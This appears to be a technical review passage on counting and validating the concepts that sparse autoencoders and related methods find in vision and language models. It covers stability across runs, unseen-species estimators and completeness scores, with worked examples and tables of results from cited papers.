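The unstable entries occupied a smaller part of the 768-dimensional space than equally large sets of stable entries did, and this part was much the same in every run. The main directions of one run's unstable entries described another run's unstable entries almost as well as that other run's own main directions did.

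Suppose, for example, that part of a layer's activity evenly fills a flat disc. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point on the disc. One run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Both sets span the same plane and reconstruct the disc perfectly. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of the three reappears at a threshold of 0.7.

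The number of entries in the plane is also arbitrary. If the dictionary has room for six directions, 60 degrees apart, any direction in the plane is within 30 degrees of one of them. The cosine between the two is then at least 0.87, and all six reappear in every run. The same plane could therefore add either zero or six stable entries to the count, depending on how many directions the dictionary has room for. A layer that represents the angle of a curve might have this problem.

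Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They spread 80 features through the whole space and put the other 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the runs recovered the plane itself. An analyst could not have learned that the plane held 20 features from the entries that recurred or from the plane's two dimensions. The test shows that crowding features into a plane is enough to make entries unstable, but not that crowding explains every unstable entry in a real network.

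### Sparsity, training length and data

The share of stable entries depends heavily on how the analyst trains the SAE. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (November 2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 entries on a small language model, Pythia-70m. They allowed k = 64, 128 or 256 entries to be active at once, and made three runs for each setting. After a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of entries had a match in both other runs at k = 64, compared with about 56 per cent at k = 128 and only 3.4 per cent at k = 256.

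One reason for the last figure is that 69 per cent of the entries at k = 256 never became active. Even among the active entries, only about 16 per cent were stable. The standard for "stable" is also weaker here than in the study with 96 runs, because an entry that reappears 80 per cent of the time would match in both other runs about 64 per cent of the time.

Longer training made entries more stable at the two lower settings. At k = 64, Lim and colleagues found that, among entries that matched in both other runs or in neither, 15 per cent were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues continued training to 10 billion tokens on GPT-2, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent. Dictionary size had an inconsistent effect. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 entries cut the unstable share from 22 to 9 per cent in one layer of GPT-2,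 but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent in one layer of Pythia-160M.

An SAE can reconstruct well before its list of entries has settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Even 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality. But for one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the entries from the 5-million-token run closely matched an entry from the 500-million-token run. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. If so, different starting weights would probably have lowered the agreement further.

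An analyst with only one run can still guess which entries would recur. Lim and colleagues found that the best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between an entry and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded entries were more likely to recur than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. Because an entry in a crowded region is more likely to have a match by chance, they also compared what activated each recurring entry and its match. The typical correlation was 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation with the entry, so most matches seem to be real.

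Neither Lim's group nor Gerasimov's changed the order of the training data between runs, so their figures may be too optimistic for an analyst who also wants the list to be reproducible when that order changes.

### Stability in vision models

The main evidence for images comes from Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*. They trained each method four times with different random seeds, paired the entries one to one, and took the average cosine similarity as the stability score. These are the results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 entries:

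| Method | Stability | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| SAE with a penalty on activity | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The two NMF methods are versions that can handle negative activations. They are stable but reconstruct much less. The archetypal SAE nearly matches the best result in each column.

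Fel and colleagues read an average score of about 0.5 as a sign that roughly half the concepts reappear in a rerun and the rest are new. That is possible, but the average would also be 0.54 if every pair had a similarity of 0.54, and then no entry would pass a threshold of 0.7. For a count, the share of entries above the threshold would be more useful than the average.

An archetypal SAE is stable because each dictionary entry must be a weighted average of centres computed from the activation vectors. Fel and colleagues used k-means to obtain 32,000 of these centres. The relaxed version lets each entry deviate slightly from its average, which allows it to reconstruct activations as well as an ordinary SAE.

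Some of the agreement may come from the set-up. In the published code, every entry starts exactly on one of the centres, so if all four runs used the same centres, they also started from the same dictionary. The entries of the archetypal dictionary are also concentrated around far fewer directions than those of the TopK dictionary, which makes high similarities easier to reach by chance. Lim and colleagues controlled for this by rotating one dictionary at random, which keeps its concentration but destroys any real correspondence. No entry then had a similarity above 0.7. The same test would be worth running here.

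Fel and colleagues also checked whether the entries were correct, using collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. Each SAE had as many entries as the set had objects, so this tested whether it could separate the objects but not whether it could count them. For each object, they looked for the entry that best indicated whether the object was in the picture. With DINOv2, average accuracy was 81 per cent for the TopK SAE and 94 per cent for the relaxed archetypal one. The 81 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because if each picture shows four of 20 objects, an entry that never becomes active is right 80 per cent of the time.

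Repeating a stable method can confirm that particular entries recur, but it can't confirm their total number. Fel and colleagues used an archetypal SAE for their larger DINOv2 dictionary, and another run would again return 32,000 entries because they set that number themselves.

### When the true features are known

Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, repeated runs on artificial data with a known answer. They drew 384 random directions in 100 dimensions, made each data point from three of them, and trained an SAE with 1,024 entries three times. Each run had different starting weights and different data. They counted a feature as recovered if some entry's direction was close enough to it, ignoring the sign. These are the numbers recovered after 10,000 training steps:

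| Threshold | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 375 | 377 | 374 |
| 0.90 | 246 | 264 | 247 |
| 0.927 | 96 | 127 | 84 |

The strictest threshold follows a published formula based on how close the known features are to one another. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.927 cuts the count by about two thirds or more, while the average similarity between a feature and its best-matching entry stays at about 0.90 across runs.

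Runs with similar totals can also recover very different features. At 0.927, the totals for runs 1 and 3 differ by only 12, but 134 features were recovered in only one of them. Overall, 55 per cent of the features were recovered in just one or two of the three runs.

Tajfar and Tajfar also proved conditions under which a recovered feature must still count as recovered in a second dictionary. Roughly, the feature must clear the threshold by more than the distance from its entry to the nearest entry in the second dictionary. These guarantees were never wrong, but they covered no recovered features from one run to another, or even between two stages of the same run. The entries near a feature had typically moved by about 21 or 22 degrees, while features typically cleared the threshold by less than 5 degrees. For now, no mathematical shortcut seems to replace repeating the run.

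### Pooling the runs

To combine runs, the analyst pools their entries and removes duplicates. Gerasimov and colleagues went through the entries in order and kept each one only if its similarity to every entry already kept was below 0.7. The order can change the count. In the earlier example of directions at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, starting with the 40-degree direction leaves one entry, while starting with either of the others leaves two.

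They then built new dictionaries of 16,384 entries from the pool and trained them briefly. A dictionary built from the entries with the highest reappearance rates reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, while one built from the entries with the lowest rates did much worse. An analyst can therefore keep only recurring entries without losing much of what the SAE captured.

A pooled count should be published with the number of runs in which each concept appeared. Here is an invented result for five runs:

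| Found in at least | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|
| 1 run | 1,500 |
| 2 runs | 1,100 |
| 3 runs | 900 |
| 4 runs | 750 |
| 5 runs | 550 |

The first row includes everything that appeared by chance in a single run, while the last row excludes any concept that even one run missed. Participants should judge the pooled list once, after duplicates are removed. If they judge each run separately, a concept that all five SAEs found may look rare because participants failed to recognise it in some of them.

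### Estimating the concepts that no run found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest after seeing only some of them. Their simplest method uses two samples. In the experiment with 384 known features, run 1 recovered 96 at the strictest threshold and run 2 recovered 127. The published figures imply that 36 features were in both lists, so run 2 found 37.5 per cent of run 1's features. If run 2 also found 37.5 per cent of all features, the total is 127/0.375, or about 339. The same calculation gives 351 for runs 1 and 3, and 305 for runs 2 and 3.

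These estimates are 9 to 21 per cent below the true 384, which is surprisingly close given that each run found at most a third of the features. But the conditions were ideal, because all the features were equally common and the answer key kept false discoveries out of the lists.

With more samples, the counts of rare species help estimate how many species were missed. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes how the naturalist Corbet, who had trapped 118 species of butterfly once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would catch if he trapped for the same length of time again. The formula that Good and Toulmin later developed alternately adds and subtracts these numbers (118 − 74 + 44 − …) and gives an estimate of 75 new species.

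Another estimator, due to Anne Chao, needs only the species found once and twice. Her 1984 paper is among the sources for *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020). Suppose each of m runs finds a concept with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probabilities that no run, exactly one run or exactly two runs find it are:

P₀ = (1 − p)^m

P₁ = m p (1 − p)^(m − 1)

P₂ = ½ m (m − 1) p² (1 − p)^(m − 2)

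Multiplying these out shows that P₀ = ((m − 1)/m) × P₁²/(2P₂), whatever the value of p. The analyst doesn't know how many concepts no run found, but can put the numbers found once (Q₁) and twice (Q₂) in place of the probabilities:

estimated total = concepts found + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

If some concepts are easier to find than others, the true total tends to be higher than this.

Researchers have used such methods outside ecology. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) cites applications to software testing and to estimating how many words Shakespeare knew, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies them to counting the theorems language models know. Using them to count the concepts in an image classifier does not seem to be established practice, so what follows is only an illustration.

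In the invented table, 1,500 concepts appeared in at least one of five runs. Of these, 400 appeared once and 200 twice. The estimate is:

1,500 + (4/5) × 400²/(2 × 200) = 1,820

About 320 concepts would then still be missing. Now suppose that half of the 400 are artefacts, such as odd directions that people named by luck. Removing them leaves 1,300 concepts, 200 of them found once, and the estimate becomes:

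1,300 + (4/5) × 200²/(2 × 200) = 1,380

Removing 200 doubtful entries lowers the estimated total by 440, because the formula squares the number of concepts found only once. These concepts also have the weakest evidence.

A sixth run would test the estimate in the illustration. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study samples that each contain many features, as a dictionary does. Their estimate of the number of new features in the next sample has the same form as a classic formula, the number of features found once divided by the number of samples. In the illustration, this gives 400/5, or 80 new concepts. If the sixth run finds 200, the analyst should not trust the estimate of 1,820.

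#### Assumptions that fail for dictionaries

A butterfly's species doesn't depend on how we count it, but whether two dictionary entries match depends on the threshold. If the threshold is too strict, one concept whose direction varies slightly across five runs is counted as five concepts, each found once, and the estimate rises sharply. A threshold that is too loose merges rare concepts into common ones.

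The formula also assumes that the list is finite. Suppose every run finds the same 1,000 concepts and adds 100 arbitrary directions from a shared subspace. After five runs the list has 1,500 entries, 500 of them found once and none found twice, so the formula divides by zero. After ten runs it has 2,000, and it keeps growing by 100 with each further run.

The runs are not independent samples of the network either. They use the same pictures, layer and method, so they miss some of the same concepts. If every SAE splits "stripes" into zebra stripes, flag stripes and deckchair stripes, no run will have a general entry for stripes, and the estimate won't include one. At best, the formula gives the number of concepts that this method would eventually find in these pictures.

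A dictionary also has a fixed size, so finding one rare concept can mean leaving out another. Reappearance rates can cluster near 0 and 1, as they did in the 96 runs, and a few runs then provide little information about the rarest entries. Some of these problems raise the estimate and others lower it, so an analyst can't assume that they cancel out.

### New images

More runs cannot reveal patterns that are missing from the pictures, so the analyst also needs to vary the pictures, for example by counting the distinct concepts found with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of them. If the count is still rising at 100,000, it is incomplete for that kind of picture. If the count levels off, that result applies only to pictures from the same source, since a million street scenes could fail to reveal any of the network's coral detectors.

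The choice of data also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activation vectors as far apart as possible. Random selection gave better reconstruction, but the more varied selection produced entries whose automatic descriptions scored better in 79 per cent of comparisons. For images, a varied selection might reveal more of the rare concepts, though the list would be less typical of the network's usual inputs.

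The pictures used to train the network affect which concepts exist in it. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) used Network Dissection to count the different concepts in each layer of a model trained on infant data. This model had fewer concepts than one trained on ImageNet, especially fewer object and scene concepts. Some of the gap may come from the fixed label list, which could suit ImageNet photographs better than an infant's view.

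### The same concept in two layers

Concepts such as "green" recur from layer to layer, so the analyst has to subtract the overlap when adding layer totals. If one layer has 120 recognised concepts, the next has 150, and 90 appear in both, the two layers have 180 distinct concepts between them.

In a transformer, the layers add to one shared vector, so the analyst can compare directions in neighbouring layers by cosine similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for GPT-2 and found that stable entries were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. This doesn't work for VGG-16, where neuron 150 in one layer doesn't correspond to neuron 150 in another. The analyst can instead compare activations on the same pictures, as Lim and colleagues did to check their matches.

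Two entries should count as one concept if they respond to the same pictures and people who have learned one from examples can predict when the other responds. The pictures must include some that could distinguish the two. For example, an early "wheel" detector that also responds to clocks and plates detects circles, so it should count separately from a later one that responds only to wheels.

Over many layers, a circle feature may turn into a wheel feature so gradually that the features match between every pair of neighbouring layers but not between the first and last. The analyst then needs a rule for where one concept ends, as when merging entries within a single dictionary. An analyst who wants to know where the network performs its computations, rather than which patterns people can recognise in it, should keep the layers separate and count the wheel once in each layer where it appears.

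### Other models

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares two vision models by looking for concepts that both have and concepts that only one has. It traces some of the differences between models to concepts that one learned and the other represents poorly.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead train one SAE on several models at once. They use DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on pictures and captions) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of entries. At each training step, they encode the activations of one randomly chosen model and use the result to reconstruct those of all three. Each entry therefore has the same number in every model, so entries do not need to be matched across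 models afterwards.

The shared entries included colours, shapes, parts and whole objects, and the more widely shared entries tended to be more important for reconstruction. Thasarathan and colleagues also found concepts that seemed to be unique to DINOv2, and some shared concepts that separate SAEs had missed. The training favours entries that help reconstruct all three models, so it may exaggerate how much the models share.

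A list covering several models should count a shared concept once, so each new model adds only the concepts that the others lacked. When counting the concepts in one network, other models can still help to check doubtful entries. If a doubtful entry for shadows under dogs also appears in two models with different training, it is less likely to be an accident of one run. Its absence from the other models would not justify removing it, because DINOv2 may have learned something that they did not.

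## Judging whether the concepts explain the model completely

A concept can recur in every run and still account for very little of what the network does. A list of well-tested concepts can also leave out something the network relies on heavily. Researchers therefore check how much of the model the listed concepts account for, which they call completeness. They use the word in at least five ways:

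- The concepts rebuild the layer's activation vectors.
- They recover the network's outputs.
- Their contributions to a prediction add up to that prediction.
- They cover everything the network has learned.
- They show how the network computes its outputs.

A list of concepts can recover all of a network's outputs and still be incomplete in other ways. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network's output is 3 times the first activation plus 4 times the second. For the activation vector (1, 1), the output is 7. If the concepts rebuild this vector as (1.8, 0.4), both activations are wrong, but the output is still 3 × 1.8 + 4 × 0.4 = 7. Similarly, a network that only has to separate animals from vehicles might also represent many breeds of dog. A single "animal" concept could recover all its outputs while leaving out nearly everything it has learned.

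Researchers can measure how well concepts rebuild activations, recover outputs or add up to predictions. It is harder to test whether the concepts cover everything the network has learned, because a full list to check against exists only for artificial data.

### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how well concepts recover the outputs. They cut the network at one layer and let only the concepts through:

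1. At each grid position, they take the dot product of the activation vector with each concept's direction.
2. They set values below a threshold to zero, because a weak reading only means that the concept is absent, and rescale the rest.
3. They train a small network to turn these readings back into activation vectors.
4. They pass the rebuilt vectors through the remaining layers of the original network and measure its accuracy.

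The score is:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) ÷ (accuracy of the original network − chance)

Suppose a 1,000-class classifier is 80 per cent accurate, random guessing is 0.1 per cent accurate, and predictions from the concepts alone are 76 per cent accurate. The score is then (76 − 0.1)/(80 − 0.1) = 0.95.

Both accuracies are measured against the correct labels, so the score doesn't show whether the two versions agree on individual pictures. If each were right on 80 out of 100 pictures, the score would be 1, even if they disagreed on 40 of them.

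A score of 0.95 also doesn't mean that the list contains 95 per cent of the concepts. In an extreme example from Yeh and colleagues, the network answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts is present. Each concept is present in half the pictures, independently of the others. If there are ten concepts, someone who knows whether each of nine is present can still only guess the answer, because the tenth can always reverse it. Nine concepts therefore score 0 and all ten score 1.

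A few concepts can also be enough for a high completeness score. For a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90 per cent accuracy, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts that together scored 0.97. Two were mostly negative and two mostly positive. The network probably detects far more than four things in a review, but it needs only a few to decide whether the review is positive or negative.

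Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that score well. For a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, they set the number of concepts at 70, then removed one of any two whose directions had a dot product above 0.95, a threshold they also chose. This left 53 concepts.

ConceptSHAP divides the credit among the concepts by averaging how much each one raises the score when it joins the list, over all possible orders. Suppose two identical wheel detectors score 0.6 whether alone or together. Whichever joins first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.3. A concept can therefore have a low share because it matters little or because the list contains a duplicate.

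### Rebuilding the activations

A trained network between the concepts and the activations can make up for some of the concepts' weaknesses. Invertible Concept Explanations (ICE), the method of *Improving Interpretability of CNN Models Using Non-Negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), uses no such network. It factorises the activations for pictures of one class into two matrices, as in dictionary learning, and multiplies them to get approximate activations. The remaining layers of the model being explained process these, and the analyst compares the resulting predictions with the model's original ones. Fel and colleagues used the same kind of test on their 10,000 ResNet50 directions.

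If only a linear step follows the layer, each concept's contribution to a class score is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, the dictionary had wheel = (1, 0, 2) and grass = (0, 3, 1), and a patch was 2 × wheel + 1 × grass, or (2, 3, 5). If a class gives the three neurons the weights (1, 0, 1), one unit of wheel adds 3 to the class score and one unit of grass adds 1. In this patch, wheel therefore contributes 6 and grass contributes 1. Their sum equals the score calculated directly from the neurons, 2 + 5 = 7.

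ICE can use different factorisations. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, reproduced the predictions best, but its concepts were the least recognisable to people, at 37.8 per cent compared with 74.4 per cent for NMF. Yeh and colleagues proved that, under very strict conditions, PCA's directions maximise a version of their completeness score. An analyst who optimises completeness alone may therefore end up with directions that people cannot easily interpret.

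### Concepts with several dimensions

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) let a concept be a subspace, such as a plane, instead of a single direction. They cluster the activation vectors and use PCA to find the main directions within each cluster, which together span the concept. They can then split any activation vector into one part per concept, plus a remainder perpendicular to all the concepts, and calculate what each part adds to a class score.

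For example, if a layer has three neurons, a class has weights w = (2, 1, 2), and a picture gives activations (3, 2, 1), the class score is 6 + 2 + 2 = 10. If one concept covers the plane of the first two neurons, it contributes 8 and the remainder contributes 2.

These contributions always add up to the class score, apart from a constant that the network adds for each class. But they would do so for any choice of concepts, because the remainder takes whatever is left. If the only concept were the third neuron, it would contribute 2 and the remainder 8. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore use a separate completeness score:

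η = 1 − |w⊥|² ÷ |w|²

Here w⊥ is the part of the class weights that lies in the remainder. With the plane as the concept, w⊥ is (0, 0, 2), so η is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. With the third neuron as the concept, η is 4/9, or 0.44. η depends on the weights, not on accuracy, so it can't be compared with the 0.95 in the earlier example.

Vielhaben and colleagues then measured how many concepts per class different methods needed to reach a score of 0.5. They used the last hidden layer of one ResNet50 and averaged over ten classes:

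| Method | Concepts per class | Average dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 |

The number of concepts varies by a factor of more than 50, although the network, layer and score are the same. Multiplying the two columns gives about 200, 210 and 150 dimensions, out of 2,048 in the layer. The methods therefore cover similar amounts of space and differ mainly in how they divide it. Vielhaben and colleagues prefer the middle row because the k-means concepts looked very broad, and PCA produced one broad concept and others that were hardly active.

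The score also depends on the network. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts scored 0.89 in an older version of ResNet50 but 0.49 in a version with the same architecture and a newer training procedure. Across the ten classes, even 30 concepts in the newer version scored lower than three in the older one. The method was the same, so the difference comes from the networks and not the analyst's choices.

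### How the errors limit one another

In September 2026, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved how several of these measures are related. They describe a method as an encoder, which turns an activation vector into concept readings, and a decoder, which turns the readings back into an activation vector. They define three errors, each a root mean square over a chosen set of pictures:

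- Reconstruction error is the distance between the original activation vectors and the rebuilt ones.
- Fidelity error is the distance between the original outputs and those the network computes from the rebuilt vectors.
- Completeness error is the distance between the original outputs and the best prediction of them that any function could make from the concept readings.

One way to predict the outputs from the readings is to decode the readings and run the rest of the network on the result. The error of this prediction is the fidelity error. The completeness error is the error of the best possible prediction from the readings, so it is at most the fidelity error.

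The next step needs an assumption, which is that the rest of the network magnifies any difference between two activation vectors by at most some fixed factor L. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For every picture, the error in the output is then at most L times the error in the rebuilt vector, and the same holds for the root mean squares. Together:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

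In the example with two neurons and the weights 3 and 4, L is the length of (3, 4), which is 5. A reconstruction error of length 1 can therefore change the output by at most 5. The error (0.6, 0.8) changes it by 5, while (0.8, −0.6), the error in the example, doesn't change it at all.

Kůr and colleagues also bound how far a sum of contributions can be from the original output. This sum includes a baseline, the output when every concept reading is zero. The attribution error is the distance from the original output to the sum, and the additivity error is the distance from the output of the rebuilt vectors to the sum. Suppose the original output is 10, the rebuilt vector gives 9.6, and the contributions add up to 9.3. The direct distance from 10 to 9.3 can't be longer than the route through 9.6, so:

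attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

Here 0.7 ≤ 0.4 + 0.3. The additivity error is zero if the decoder and the rest of the network only form weighted sums and add constants. This holds for class scores calculated from the last hidden layer with NMF, PCA or an ordinary SAE.

When concepts interact, their contributions may not add up to the output, even if the reconstruction is perfect. For example, suppose the output is "red" × "truck" and both readings are 1, so the output is 1. Measured by what each concept adds on its own, both contributions are 0. Measured by how much the output falls when each concept is removed, both are 1, which makes a total of 2. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on this additivity error that depends on how quickly the output's slopes can change and how large the readings are. In this example, the limit is 2 and the actual error is 1.

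The limits held in every test on a ResNet-50, with five methods and 5, 25 or 50 concepts, but some were very loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. For the one method with a nonlinear decoder, the limit on the attribution error was too high by a factor of hundreds or more. An analyst who has the network can measure the fidelity error directly by running the network on the rebuilt vectors.

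Kůr and colleagues note that their results don't establish what the concepts mean. The errors are also averages over the chosen pictures, so a small error on street scenes doesn't guarantee a small one on medical scans.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid the gap between rebuilt and original outputs by designing the network around its concepts. Their classifier, FaCT, contains an SAE, and the later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction. They use a type of layer whose output for any given picture can be written as a weighted sum of its inputs, so the contributions add up exactly to that output. In one picture of a school bus, an early "yellow" concept supplies 4.3 per cent of the class score. Analysts can also trace contributions from one layer's concepts to another's. But the method doesn't explain an ordinary classifier that somebody else has trained, and the designers still choose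 the number of SAE entries.

### From completeness to a count

Any full set of independent directions can rebuild a layer's activations perfectly, so a perfect rebuild from 512 concepts doesn't show that the layer has 512 concepts. In a layer with two neurons, for example, the activation vector (3, 1) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). Either pair of directions can rebuild every possible vector in that layer.

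Recovering the outputs doesn't help to choose between the two sets of directions. If the neurons have output weights 1 and 2, the vector (3, 1) produces an output of 5. The contributions are 3 and 2 with the neurons' own directions, and 6 and −1 with the other two, so both pairs add up to 5.

When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, the rotated directions matched far fewer named concepts than the neurons did, even though both rebuild the layer perfectly. An analyst therefore can't use completeness alone to judge which directions people would recognise.

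Completeness doesn't determine the number of concepts. If a layer's activations fill all 512 of its dimensions, an analyst needs at least 512 single directions to rebuild every vector, but can use more. If a concept can be a subspace, one concept that spans the whole layer is also enough. Yeh and colleagues' score sets weak and negative readings to zero, so 512 arbitrary directions may not score 1. With a threshold of zero, an analyst could recover the negative readings by adding the opposite of every direction, for a total of 1,024 directions.

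Completeness doesn't determine which entries an SAE learns, even when one direction matters far more than any other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models in which a single direction held 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers. Although one dictionary entry could have represented this direction, the SAEs typically combined 38 to 106 entries, whose other components cancelled out. A second run used an almost entirely different set. One direction can therefore add dozens of candidates to the total.

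Removing an entry and measuring the damage didn't identify the concepts that recur across runs. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 entries whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random entries. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on activity, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6 to 95 per cent, while the reconstruction hardly changed. So dictionaries that are almost equally complete can give very different lists.

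Conversely, an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right concepts. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. They gave each SAE 3,200 entries and the correct average number of active features. All four types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features (about 220 to 290), and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

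### Scoring only the recognised concepts

The analyst can connect completeness to a count of recognised concepts by discarding every candidate that people failed to recognise and recalculating the score. Suppose 53 candidates give 76 per cent accuracy and a score of 0.95, as in the earlier example, and people recognise 30 of them. The analyst retrains the small network on those 30 alone. If accuracy falls to 60 per cent, the score is (60 − 0.1)/(80 − 0.1) = 0.75.

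Reporting "30 recognised concepts, with a completeness of 0.75" is much more informative than reporting either number alone. An arbitrary set of directions may have a completeness of 1 before the test of whether people recognise them, but if nobody recognises any, all of them are removed and completeness falls to 0.

The recognised and unrecognised candidates carry much of the same information, so the drop of 0.20 doesn't measure how much of the model depends on the unrecognised ones. The 23 unrecognised candidates might reach 64 per cent accuracy by themselves, which is a score of 0.80. The analyst should also test 30 random directions. If these score 0.70, the recognised concepts are only slightly better than a random set of the same size.

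A harder problem is that an activation can carry more information than people recognise in it. Participants may be able to predict whether a "dog face" entry will be active but not whether its activation will be 3.1 or 3.4, and that difference might help the network tell a terrier from a hound. The score of 0.75 would then include information nobody has understood. If participants can predict only whether an entry will be active, one remedy is to replace each activation with "present" or "absent" before calculating the score.

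*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) describes a stricter version of this test for a language model. Another model predicted each sparse feature's activations from a written explanation, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions. With every feature replaced, the language model did only about as well as a version trained on 10 to 15 per cent of the data. Setting the output of the block of neurons being explained to zero was about equally bad. Results improved when the researchers matched the predictions to the real distribution of activations. The explanations therefore left out much of what the features contributed, although part of the loss may have occurred because the other model predicted poorly from good explanations. For images, the same test could use predictions from people who have learned the concepts from examples.

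### What the remainder may contain

Patterns that people can't see, such as those Mouton and colleagues isolated in medical images, may account for some of what the recognised concepts leave unexplained. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set of concepts scores high but makes no sense to people, the network may base its decisions on things that are hard to explain.

The remainder can also include ordinary concepts that the method missed. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the part of language model activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. A linear function of the original activations predicted about half of this error vector, so at least some of it has a simple structure. A larger dictionary may not capture it, because larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

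Training data also affects what an SAE leaves out. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same language model. The general-purpose SAEs left more linear structure unexplained, which suggests they missed features specific to medicine. An SAE trained on everyday photographs might similarly miss features of X-rays.

An SAE can explain most of the variance overall and still miss much of the variance outside one dominant direction. In one of the language models that Delisle and Tan studied, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. This can happen because the dominant direction makes up so much of the total. If it held 99 per cent of the variance and the SAE rebuilt it perfectly, the SAE could lose half of everything else and still explain 99.5 per cent.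 Vision transformers can also have unusually large activations, so the 88 per cent of variance explained for DINOv2 would be easier to interpret with a separate figure for each of the largest directions.

Rare concepts have little effect on an average score. If a concept decides the answer for one test picture in 10,000, leaving it out can lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Leaving out a concept that never appears in the test pictures doesn't lower the score. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the features the SAEs found were almost all among the most common. An analyst who cares about rare concepts has to collect pictures that contain them and calculate the score on those pictures separately.

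### Coverage and redundancy

Some researchers measure coverage, which is how many cases a short list accounts for. Canizales and colleagues, whose test of vocabulary size appeared earlier, looked for small sets of concepts sufficient to explain a vision model's answer. For each of the four behaviours they studied, at least one of their methods explained every picture with five or fewer of these sets, and the next best method needed at most ten, although there were thousands of possible explanations. A list can therefore cover every picture without including all the concepts.

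Completeness scores usually don't fall when a list contains duplicates, so a separate measure has to catch them. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, use three scores for lists of five concepts that describe a text's activation vector in a language model:

- Coverage is how many of the text's main concepts the list represents.
- Importance is how much each listed concept matters to the text.
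- Redundancy is the share of listed concepts that nearly repeat an earlier one, such as "Fishing" after "Fisheries".

A near-duplicate gets no credit for importance. Of the three methods compared, one had repeats in 24 per cent of its answers on one collection of texts and 31 per cent on another, while the other two stayed below about 10 per cent.

These scores would suit a list of visual concepts too, but Balasubramanian and Feizi judge coverage against the text itself or against concepts that people wrote down for it. Judging pictures the same way would bring back a fixed label list, and it would measure whether the list of concepts includes what people notice in the pictures, which isn't necessarily what the network has learned.

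Another way to look for redundancy is to remove one concept at a time, retrain the small network and see whether the completeness score falls. This test can undercount recognisable concepts. If the list includes "car", removing "wheel" may not change the score, even though people recognise the two as different concepts. The smallest list that reaches a given score is therefore a useful summary, but its length isn't a count of the distinct concepts.

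### Whether completeness is a reasonable goal

Yeh and colleagues argue for completeness because ten concepts may each look important and together still be far from enough to explain the predictions. Vielhaben and colleagues consider completeness crucial for auditing models and for scientific discovery. They also warn that methods favouring interpretable concepts can make a network look easier to understand than it is.

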